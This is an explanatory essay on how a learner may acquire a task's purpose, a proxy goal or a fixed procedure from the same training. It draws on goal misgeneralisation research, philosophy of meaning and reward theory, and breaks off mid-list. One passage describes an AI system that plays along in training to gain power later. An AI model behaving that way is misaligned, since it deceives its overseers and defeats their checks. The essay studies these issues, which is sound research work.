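# Learning the purpose of a task or only one way of performing it

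## What a learner can acquire from the same training

A learner's behaviour during training may not show whether it has learned the purpose of a task or only one way of performing it. A learner that gets every training case right may have acquired a fixed routine, an aim that only happened to coincide with its teacher's, or the teacher's own aim, with or without the teacher's reason for having it. Psychologists face this problem when they ask what a rat or a child has learned from practice, and engineers face it when a machine that passed its tests does something useless or harmful in a situation the tests left out.

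### One robot, four things it may have learned

Suppose an office manager trains a delivery robot to carry a parcel from the mail room to a colleague called Dana. Every training run begins at ten in the morning, Dana always sits at desk 4, and the robot always takes the left of the office's two corridors. The parcel holds papers that Dana's team has to sign before a courier leaves at noon, and every run has ended well before then. The robot has completed a thousand runs and delivered the parcel each time.

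A *task* is a set of situations and a standard for which responses or outcomes in them are correct. The manager's standard is that Dana gets the parcel, and at least four quite different robots would have met it in all thousand deliveries. A route-repeater has stored a sequence of movements that ends with letting go of the parcel. A desk-seeker heads for desk 4 by any open route. A Dana-seeker looks for Dana. A reason-knower also looks for Dana, but because Dana's team needs the papers by noon. The robots behave differently once something in the office changes.

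| What the manager has got | A trolley blocks the left corridor | Dana moves to desk 9 | Dana is on leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route-repeater | Drives up to the trolley and stays there | Leaves the parcel at desk 4 | Leaves the parcel at desk 4 |
| Desk-seeker | Takes the right corridor to desk 4 | Leaves the parcel at desk 4 | Leaves the parcel at desk 4 |
| Dana-seeker | Takes the right corridor to Dana | Brings the parcel to desk 9 | Searches for Dana, then returns with the parcel |
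| Reason-knower | Takes the right corridor to Dana | Brings the parcel to desk 9 | Gives the parcel to someone on Dana's team before noon |

The route-repeater has a *procedure*, a way of acting that stays the same even when it no longer brings about the outcome somebody wants. When Dana moves, the route-repeater completes every step correctly and leaves the parcel on an empty desk.

The desk-seeker adjusts its means to an end, but the end is wrong. The *intended goal*, or purpose, is the outcome wanted by whoever set the task, in this case that Dana has the parcel. The desk-seeker instead has a *proxy goal*, an outcome that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. Which goal counts as the proxy therefore depends on what the manager wants, not on anything in the robot. If the manager had wanted the papers at desk 4 because the scanner is there, the desk-seeker would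 have had the intended goal and the Dana-seeker the proxy, even though all thousand runs would have looked the same.

A *rationale* is the reason somebody wants the intended goal, and knowing it lets a learner decide cases that nobody foresaw. When Dana is on leave, a robot that has learned only to take the papers to Dana is of no use, even though it has learned exactly what the manager asked for. A robot that knows the reason for the request can work out that a teammate will do. But it also has more room for error. If the papers were confidential and nobody had told the robot, handing them to a teammate would be worse than bringing them back.

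There are more than four possibilities. A robot might look for whoever sits nearest the window, if that was always Dana, or it might care only about scoring well with the manager. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the same point about AI systems. It lists a system that wants reward, one that plays along in training to gain power later, and one with a patchwork of narrower aims that fit the training situations. It argues that all of them could behave alike until training ends.

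### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Each of these robots has a *policy*, a learned or written rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. In the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare a policy to what psychologists call a set of stimulus–response rules, and say it may be as simple as a lookup table or involve an extensive search. The route-repeater's policy is close to a lookup table, and the reason-knower's probably needs some planning.

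A *reward function* scores states, actions or transitions with a number, and training adjusts the learner to maximise the total. The manager could give a reward of 1 when Dana takes the parcel and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto, in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The manager's reward fits that advice because it depends on Dana and not on the corridor. All four robots still collect it, 1 per run and 1,000 in total, because Dana was always sitting where the route-repeater stopped.

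*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward rather than being told which action was right, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high rewards.

In *imitation learning*, the learner gets recordings of an expert instead of a score. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. In the most familiar form, the recordings are pairs (s, a) of a situation s and the action a the expert took in it, and the learner tries to choose the same action as the expert in every situation. The delivery robot's manager, for example, might steer it by remote control a thousand times and then let it drive itself.

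Under the reward above, a robot that took the right corridor would lose nothing, but judged against recordings of the manager's driving, it would be making a mistake. Whether it really is a mistake depends on what the manager meant to show, and a recording of movements does not settle that. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists "What should we imitate?" among the questions a designer has to answer, because recordings also contain motions that the learner should leave out. It divides the field into methods that replicate the expert's behaviour directly and methods that try to work out the hidden objective behind it, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way. They expect the "why"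 to carry over better when the surroundings or the task change.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations met in training and how often each occurs. The delivery robot has a very narrow one, with one desk, one open route and one starting time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call such unvarying features "fixed" and point out that training always has many of them, including some that nobody thinks to list. Their example is an imagined scheduling assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user, and keeps booking them when the user would rather have a video call.

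*Generalisation* is what a learner does in situations it did not encounter in training. All four robots generalise, but in different ways, as the table shows. Judging any of them to be right requires a standard from outside the training record.

Engineers usually test a trained system on data held back at random, but this does not help much here. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that such a test supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Systems that pass it equally well can still behave differently on data from a different distribution. If the manager held back two hundred of the thousand runs for testing, the route-repeater would pass on all of them.

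### Distinguishing cases

The manager needs a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which two candidate goals or procedures call for different behaviour. If the policies of two robots, π₁ and π₂, satisfy π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every training situation s, a distinguishing case is a situation s* outside training where π₁(s*) ≠ π₂(s*).

The idea has an exact counterpart in program synthesis, where software writes a program from a few example inputs and outputs. Many programs usually fit the examples, so the software may return one that fits them all but isn't what the user meant. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) defines a distinguishing input as one on which two programs that fit all the examples so far produce different outputs. The user's correct output for that input rules out at least one of the two programs. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review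 of the field, describes this kind of question to the user as one remedy for the ambiguity. The other is a built-in preference, for instance for the simplest program that fits. Such a preference always produces an answer, but the answer is wrong if the user wanted a different program.

How much a case reveals depends on which candidates have not been ruled out. The four robots form six pairs. The trolley separates three of them, because it distinguishes only the route-repeater from the rest. Dana's move to desk 9 separates four, and Dana's leave separates five. Together, the trolley and the leave distinguish all four robots. Even so, the move to desk 9 is the clearest test of whether a robot has the intended goal, because the goal can still be achieved that day and a robot either achieves it or doesn't.

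A route-repeater with a stored detour for blocked corridors would get round the trolley as well as any of the others. Passing one such test therefore rules out only the procedure that fails it, and the robot may still be following a longer one. We can be confident that a robot has a goal only if it succeeds in many varied cases, preferably ones that no designer could have built a detour for.

### Three questions to keep apart

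Shah and colleagues define having a goal in a deliberately undemanding way. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if we can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well there, even if the system contains no representation of the goal. By this definition, all four robots, including the route-repeater, have the goal of reaching Dana during training. The definition therefore distinguishes them only if we also specify which other settings count. Alternatively, we can look for the difference inside the learner, in the condition it responds to. Philosophers describe this contrast using the terms extension, the set of cases to which a rule applies, and intension, the condition that determines which cases those are.

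Whether the training evidence can settle which goal an agent learns is a separate question, and answering it requires no knowledge of existing machines. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls all the reward functions that fit what a trained agent does in the situations it visited in training the "training-compatible goal set". For the delivery robot, the set includes "Dana has the parcel", "the parcel is at desk 4" and many others, and more runs of the same kind will not rule any of these out. Shah and colleagues say that which goal a system acquires then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which a neural network starts. If the manager understood those biases well enough, they could perhaps predict the robot's goal without seeing a case that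 distinguishes between the candidates. Without that understanding, the manager may end up with a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to fetch a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level, and it ran past the coin's new position once the experimenters moved it.

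Experiments can test whether existing learners acquire purposes, and those with simulated robot arms come close to the delivery example. LIBERO is a widely used set of tasks for such arms, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The policies that control the arms take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took policies that succeed in over 90% of the standard tests, where the layout barely differs from training, and changed one thing at a time. When they moved the bottle, the arm reached for its old position. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

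Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised sequences of action. There is strong evidence that the policies do not track the object, but weaker evidence of what they do instead. An arm that reaches for the object's old position could be repeating a stored motion, like the route-repeater, or heading for a stored destination, like the desk-seeker. Placing an obstacle in the arm's path would help to distinguish the two.

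Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, trace the failure to the training distribution. Each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, so each object always appears in about the same place. They generated about 130,000 new demonstrations with objects and furniture in new places, and trained a policy that receives an explicit list of objects and their positions. It succeeded in 55% of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, compared with at most 11% for six earlier policies. Part of that gap comes from differences in the instructions the testers gave. When the instructions come from the same source, the best earlier policy rises from 1% to 26% on changed tasks, while the new one scores 52%. Singh and Kanjilal also shuffled the positions on the list while leaving the camera images correct, and success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy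 evidently uses the listed positions rather than replaying a stored motion. However, because they changed both the data and the policy's design, the improvement can't be attributed to the varied layouts alone.

Handling an object takes more than finding it. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers heavier, as if someone had filled them, and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. All six policies succeeded less often with the heavier objects. Three changed their movements in response to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. The other three lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the lighter ones.

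The same ambiguity arises when training language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on chats expressing preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. Two models first trained on documents giving different reasons for these preferences extended them to new subjects in different ways. But such preparation can have little influence after some kinds of later training. In a different experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that models with different preparation of this kind behaved very differently after training on demonstrations, but almost alike after reinforcement learning in which they did not reason before answering.

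## Extension and intension in learning

In training, the desk-seeker and the Dana-seeker made the same thousand deliveries, although one was looking for a desk and the other for a person. Philosophers would say that over those runs, the robots' rules had the same *extension* (the cases a rule covers) but different *intensions* (the conditions that pick those cases out).

### Hearts, kidneys and possible worlds

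In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. O. Quine (1951) uses "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as an example of terms that may have the same extension but differ in meaning. If every creature with a heart also had a kidney, and vice versa, a zoologist could correctly list the creatures with kidneys by copying a list of those with hearts. A single animal born with a heart and no kidneys would make the copied list wrong.

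The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a similar distinction in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), between the thing an expression refers to and its sense, roughly the way it picks that thing out. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but people had to learn this by observation. In Frege's example from geometry, the lines a, b and c each join a corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side, and all three meet at one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" therefore refer to the same point in every triangle, but they differ in sense because they give different ways of finding it.

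In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap defined extension and intension in a way that logicians could calculate with. Two predicates have the same extension if they hold for the same individuals. They also have the same intension if the rules of the language are enough to show that they hold for the same individuals, without any facts about the world. The extension of "creature with a heart" is the class of animals that have hearts, and its intension is the property of having a heart.

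Carnap made this exact by using complete descriptions of ways the world could be, which philosophers now usually call possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* explains, an intension can then be a function from possible worlds to extensions. Let H(w) be the set of creatures with hearts in world w, and K(w) the set of creatures with kidneys. The two terms have the same extension if H(w) = K(w) in the actual world. They have the same intension only if H(w) = K(w) in every possible world, which is false because some possible world contains an animal with a heart and no kidneys.

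By this test, Frege's two descriptions of the triangle's centre have the same intension, because they pick out the same point in every world. Frege's senses are therefore finer than Carnap's intensions. Carnap also saw a need for something finer, since "John believes that it is raining" may change from true to false when we replace "it is raining" with a sentence that has the same intension. Philosophers call a concept *hyperintensional* if it distinguishes between contents that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) compares "2 + 2 = 4" with "equilateral triangles are equiangular". Both are true in every world, but they seem to be about different things.

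Quine doubted that anyone had a clear account of sameness of meaning. One of his objections to Carnap's method is that it treats basic sentences as independent, so a description it counts as possible may describe John as both a bachelor and married. Carnap later proposed extra rules to exclude such combinations, but which intensions are the same then depends on which rules someone chooses. If the manager counts only worlds in which Dana sits at desk 4, "take it to Dana" and "take it to desk 4" apply to the same cases in all of them.

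### Two programs that compute one function

Mathematicians face the same choice about functions. In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, Alonzo Church (1941) treats two functions as the same "in extension" if they accept the same arguments and give the same value for each. Under a stricter standard, two rules that always give the same results can still differ in meaning, and so count as different functions "in intension". Church wrote that there are "many notions" of function in intension, some stricter than others.

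Insertion sort and merge sort are programs that return the same answer for every list of numbers but compute it differently. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Given 3, 1, 2, it starts with 3, puts 1 in front of it, and then puts 2 between them. Merge sort splits the list into two parts, sorts each part, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. In the worst case, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons on a list of 1,000 numbers, while merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

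An examiner who sees only the sorted lists has to give both programs the same mark. An examiner who also times the programs could tell them apart, but running time would then be part of the task, and the two programs would no longer give the same response. Similarly, if the manager doesn't care which corridor the delivery robot takes, the choice of corridor is just part of how the robot does the task. But the choice may be part of the task itself if the left corridor has a new carpet.

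Two rules can give different answers, perhaps only in cases that nobody has tried, or they can give the same answer in every possible case and differ only in how they work. People often confuse these two situations because in both, the examples seen so far fit either rule. More examples can reveal a difference in answers, but no number of examples can reveal a difference that lies only in how the rules work.

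### Rules that agree only so far

Nelson Goodman's "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns answers that nobody has seen yet. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for an emerald first dug up after that date.

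Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Somebody who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions, and "grue" has no such record. The emeralds examined so far fit both words, so the preference comes from the history of the people making the prediction.

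Saul Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) uses arithmetic. Suppose that somebody has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function he calls *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Question | Answer by plus | Answer by quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
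| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 (57 × 57) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and disagree on every other pair of whole numbers. A record of a person's correct sums for any or all of those pairs therefore fits both functions.

Asking for 68 + 57 eliminates this version of quus but not the version that departs from addition at 1,000. For any finite list of sums, some rule matches addition on the whole list and gives 5 everywhere else. A learner who generalises at all must prefer some of these rules to others before the evidence eliminates any. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett borrows the older vocabulary and calls a general rule that reproduces a task's correct responses an "intensional solution". Rewards are similarly ambiguous, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

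Kripke raises a more radical problem than a failed prediction. He imagines a sceptic who knows everything about the person's past behaviour and thoughts, and who still asks what makes it true that the person meant plus all along. Pointing out that plus is simpler doesn't answer the sceptic, because simplicity may be a reason to pick one hypothesis over another, but it doesn't make either of them true. Kripke also considers machines. A calculator is finite and sometimes breaks down, and we can call one of its outputs a malfunction only if we have already settled which function it was meant to compute. That depends on the designer's intentions, much as the delivery robot's goal counted as a proxy only because of what the manager wanted.

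### When the examples never run out

Learning theorists have studied what happens if the learner eventually sees every case. E. Mark Gold proposed the standard model in the 1960s, and *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the four decades of work that followed. The teacher picks a computable function f and supplies f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on without end. After each value, the learner guesses a program for f. Under Gold's criterion, *identification in the limit*, the learner succeeds if it changes its guess only finitely many times and its final program computes f without errors.

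Suppose the function either adds 1 to every number, or adds 1 up to some point beyond 57 and gives 5 from there on. A learner can guess "adds 1" until an unexpected 5 turns up, and then switch to the program that gives 5 from that point on. It changes its guess at most once and identifies every function of this kind in the limit. But if the function adds 1 to every number, the learner is right from the start and the data never prove it.

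A more lenient criterion, *behaviourally correct learning*, comes from Jānis Bārzdiņš, and John Case and Carl Smith compared it with Gold's in 1983. The learner may go on changing its program for ever, so long as all its programs from some point on compute the right function. Let pₙ be the program it names after n examples, and let φₚ be the function that program p computes. The two criteria are then:

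- identification in the limit: there are a program p and a number N such that pₙ = p for every n ≥ N, and φₚ = f;
- behaviourally correct learning: there is a number N such that pₙ computes f for every n ≥ N.

A learner that settles on one correct program satisfies both criteria. The converse fails, because a learner can get some classes of functions right for ever even though no learner can settle on a single correct program for each function in them. *Inductive Inference*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, confirms this, and also confirms that no learner satisfies the lenient criterion for all computable functions.

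The difference arises because a learner cannot always tell whether a program needs correcting. Zeugmann and Zilles describe "self-describing" functions, whose first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes the whole function. Learning one is trivial, because the learner reads f(0) and keeps that program. A weaker condition lets the program fail on at most one input, where it may give a wrong answer or run for ever.

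A behaviourally correct learner can still succeed by keeping a table of all the values it has seen. Its program looks up the table first and runs program f(0) only if the table has no entry. Once the table includes the faulty input, every later program is correct. But the table keeps growing, so the program is different each time. The learner cannot reliably add just the one entry it needs and stop, because when a program has not produced an output yet, there is no general way to know whether it ever will.

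No other method of settling on a guess works for all these functions. For any given learner, we can build a program that gives its own number as its first value, leaves the next input blank, and answers 0 on all later inputs. The program simulates the learner on two continuations, one with 0 in the blank and one with 1. If the learner changes its guess on either, the program fills the blank with the number that caused the change, leaves a new blank further on and repeats the simulation. If this repeats forever, the program computes a function on which the learner never settles. If it stops, one blank remains, and the class contains both the function that has 0 there and the function that has 1. The learner ends on the same guess for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

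Even identification in the limit requires only that the learner eventually settle on a program that gives correct answers, which need not be the teacher's program. If the teacher had insertion sort in mind, a learner that settles on merge sort has succeeded. Real training also stops after finitely many examples, so the learner may still end up with something like quus.

### Whether a purpose is finer than its outcomes

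Suppose one robot finds Dana by recognising her and another by looking her up in a seating register that is never wrong. Both deliver correctly in every possible case. If learning the purpose means bringing about the intended outcome whenever possible, both have learned it. But some philosophers think this definition leaves out part of having a purpose, because a person can intend one thing and not another even when the two are true in exactly the same possible worlds.

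Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue for this with the example of a citizen who pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. Her monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. In every world that follows the monarchy's customs, "her taxes are paid" is true exactly when "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" is true. She knows this, but while she intends to pay her taxes, she may not intend the money to be spent on ceremonies. They explain this by what she controls, since she decides whether to pay but has no say in how the monarch spends the money.

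In their formal account, an agent in world w intends a proposition α if it meets two conditions:

1. α is true in every world that would fulfil the agent's intentions;
2. α is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is trying to solve in w.

Paying taxes and funding ceremonies either both meet the first condition or both fail it. If her problem is how to stay out of trouble, only paying taxes meets the second. The account still commits people to any consequences of what they intend that also help solve their problem.

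Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein's rival theory from 2023 also ties intentions to the agent's problem, but describes the problem as a way of dividing up possible worlds. According to Khaitovich and Özgün, this explains why people needn't intend everything that follows from their plans, but it still can't separate two basic propositions that are true in the same worlds. In another of their counterexamples, a customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13) by number. That train is by definition the one that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over a ticket for it, but need not be thinking about the platform or the time.

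Many philosophers reject such fine distinctions. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality* summarizes their view as "no distinctions in reality without a modal distinction", which means that two facts that obtain in the same possible worlds are one fact. Robert Stalnaker argued that people who seem to believe only one of two equivalent claims haven't fully grasped what one of the sentences expresses. His argument doesn't explain the taxpayer's case, because she knows that neither claim can be true without the other.

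Timothy Williamson's objection is harder to answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, we readily accept that Richard's actions made Edward a king but hesitate over whether they made him a male monarch. If "king" and "male monarch" mean the same, that hesitation doesn't reflect a real difference. Williamson thinks such reactions come from mental shortcuts, such as judging an explanation by how well it would answer the question "why?". A theory that adds distinctions to accommodate them is overfitting, like a curve that bends to pass through a bad measurement. The judgement about the taxpayer could have the same source, because "to fund the ceremonies" would be an odd answer to "why did she pay?". Critics reply that psychological evidence counts against some of the shortcuts Williamson describes.

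This dispute matters less to a learner than it might seem, because the equivalence in these stories often holds only in a restricted set of worlds. If the monarch started spending the money on roads, a citizen who wanted to avoid prosecution would go on paying, while one who paid for the sake of the ceremonies might stop. If the printer put the wrong time on a ticket for train (2;13), a clerk who went by the number would still hand it over, but one who went by platform and time would leave it in the pile. Seating registers are sometimes wrong too. In such cases, a difference in purpose leads to a difference in behaviour, so learning the purpose of a task is mostly learning what to do in cases that nobody has tried. If two robots really would deliver alike in every case, the manager wouldn't need to settle which of them intends to reach Dana.

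How a learner works can still be useful evidence about those untried answers. Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, contrasts two ways of dealing with a program. Someone who can only run it sees only finitely many inputs and outputs in any finite time. Someone who has its code can examine how it works, and in a program for quus might find the line that checks whether a number is less than 57. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its code computes addition. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a procedure for every property that depends only on the function a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. People can still settle the question for particular programs, especially those written to be readable.

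## How goals and means are written down formally

In some programming notations, the programmer writes down an outcome and the machine works out the steps, while in others the programmer writes down only the steps. The choice matters to the office manager, who can use a written goal to check before the first run whether the robot will look for Dana or for desk 4.

### Goal states and recipes

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the machine can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts. The goal is a partial description of a state. *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* (2022) defines it as the set of conditions we want to achieve with the available actions. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where those conditions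 hold. The delivery task could look like this:

- initial state: the robot and the parcel are in the mail room, Dana is at desk 4, both corridors are open;
- goal: has(Dana, parcel);
- one possible plan: pick up the parcel, take the left corridor, go to desk 4, hand over the parcel.

Everything in the plan is a means, and the planner may replace any of it. If a trolley blocks the left corridor, the planner returns a plan that uses the right corridor. A desk-seeker would have the goal at(parcel, desk 4) instead, so anyone who can read the two goals can tell the robots apart, even if all their deliveries have been identical.

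A goal state describes only the final outcome. A plan that takes the parcel round the car park and arrives at five o'clock is as valid as any other, unless the manager adds conditions to exclude it. If Dana is on leave, no plan exists and the planner reports failure, because the goal has(Dana, parcel) doesn't allow delivery to a teammate.

Hierarchical planning starts from a task to carry out. According to *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), an abstract task takes the place of the goal state, and the planner breaks it down using rules called methods. A method works like a rule of grammar. In the notation of *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020), a method (c, ω′) turns the task sequence ω c ω″ into ω ω′ ω″, and the planner goes on replacing tasks until only executable actions remain. The manager might write two methods:

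- deliver → pick up the parcel, travel, put down the parcel;
- travel → take the left corridor, go to desk 4.

A solution must be executable, and the planner must be able to derive it from the methods. So when the trolley blocks the left corridor, there is no solution, even though the right corridor is open. When Dana moves to desk 9, the planner finds a valid solution, but it leaves the parcel on an empty desk. These two rules formally describe the route-repeater. *HyperTensioN* compares the unstated goal to a cake, which results from following a recipe even though no step is "have a cake".

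People accept this loss because methods store what experts know about how to do a job and spare the planner a long search. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes them as encoding "standard operating procedures". Methods can also be more flexible than the two above. In *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), each method has a precondition, so the manager could write one method for when the left corridor is open and another for when it isn't. The manager could also add a goal state and check the finished plan against it. This check would expose the mistake about desk 9, but the planner still couldn't reach the goal unless some method led to it.

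### Keeping the goal and the plans apart

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) complained that existing frameworks for programming software agents had plans, or "goals-to-do", but no declarative goals. A *declarative goal* describes the state an agent is trying to reach, while a *procedural goal* is a set of procedures for the agent to carry out. Designers had good reason to favour procedures, since an agent in a fast-changing environment may not have time to plan from scratch.

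Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, proposed a construct that holds both: Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and give up if f becomes true". For the delivery robot, it could be:

- s: has(Dana, parcel);
- P: if the left corridor is open, take it to Dana's desk; if the right corridor is open, take that;
- f: on_leave(Dana).

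The agent checks s and f before it starts and after every step. It stops with success when s becomes true and with failure when f does. If a plan ends and neither is true, the agent tries again.

Recording a goal separately from the procedures for reaching it lets an agent distinguish the success of a plan from the success of the goal. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a hungry cat that plans to jump from a chair to a table with food on it. If somebody moves the chair, the plan fails, but the cat still wants the food and looks for another way up. If the cat finds food on a shelf along the way, it has reached its goal and drops the rest of the plan. If somebody moves the food instead, the cat completes its plan but finds the table empty and is still hungry. An agent with only the procedures couldn't make these distinctions or notice that two of its goals conflict.

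But s and f are conditions on what the agent believes, so a robot that mistakes a visitor for Dana will hand over the parcel and stop. Someone also has to think of f in advance. If the failure condition is on_leave(Dana), the robot gives up when it believes Dana is on leave, but it has no instructions for what to do next. Without that condition, it may keep trying until Dana returns.

### Reward in a Markov decision process

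Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step and not on what happened before. A run that earns the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

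r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy is its expected return from the starting state. The policy is the means, and the goal is whatever gives a policy a high value.

Numbers can express degrees, which a goal state cannot. Suppose the robot earns 1 when Dana takes the parcel, and γ is 0.99. A delivery after 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and one after 30 steps about 0.74, so the robot should take the shorter route. But a dash that takes 5 steps and loses the parcel one time in ten is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.86, more than either. By choosing these numbers, the manager has decided, possibly without noticing, how much reliability to trade for speed.

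A reward can also express a pure procedure. If the manager gives 1 for every movement along the stored route and 0 for any other movement, the route-repeater is the best possible robot. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what you want achieved is good, but the formalism doesn't require it.

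Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

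### A request that no reward expresses

To test the hypothesis, we need a description of tasks that doesn't already use rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who will maximise whatever reward Alice writes. They consider three things that Alice's task could be:

- a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must give all of them the highest value and every other policy a lower one;
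- an ordering of policies, which the values must match;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, which the returns must match.

For each kind, they proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. A counterexample needs only two states and two actions. Suppose the robot makes one trip every morning and one every afternoon, and the manager wants the carpets in the two corridors to wear evenly. The acceptable policies are those that use different corridors in the morning and the afternoon. Let m be the reward for a morning trip and a the reward for an afternoon trip, with L or R marking the corridor used.

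| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Value of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | m(L) + γa(R) |
| Right | Left | Yes | m(R) + γa(L) |
| Left | Left | No | m(L) + γa(L) |
| Right | Right | No | m(R) + γa(R) |

Every day is the same, so each policy's total value is its value for one day multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²). The daily values of the two acceptable policies add up to m(L) + m(R) + γa(L) + γa(R), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible daily value V, the unacceptable ones must also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V and are optimal too. The same result follows from considering each state separately. If left–right and right–left are both optimal, then either corridor is optimal in the morning and either is optimal in the afternoon, so every combination is optimal.

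Abel and colleagues also consider a more lenient rule, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. That doesn't help with the carpets, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others if the two pairs have the same sum.

Their other counterexample, which matters more for learning, is that no reward can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. A manager has this kind of preference if they prefer the Dana-seeker to the desk-seeker in an office where Dana never moves.

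Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the problem became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these figures don't measure how often a real request would fail. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to visit that step, with later visits discounted. Alice can therefore use linear programming, a standard method, to quickly find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But she has to know the environment exactly, and even if some reward expresses a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

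### When a reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. They then state five axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
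3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

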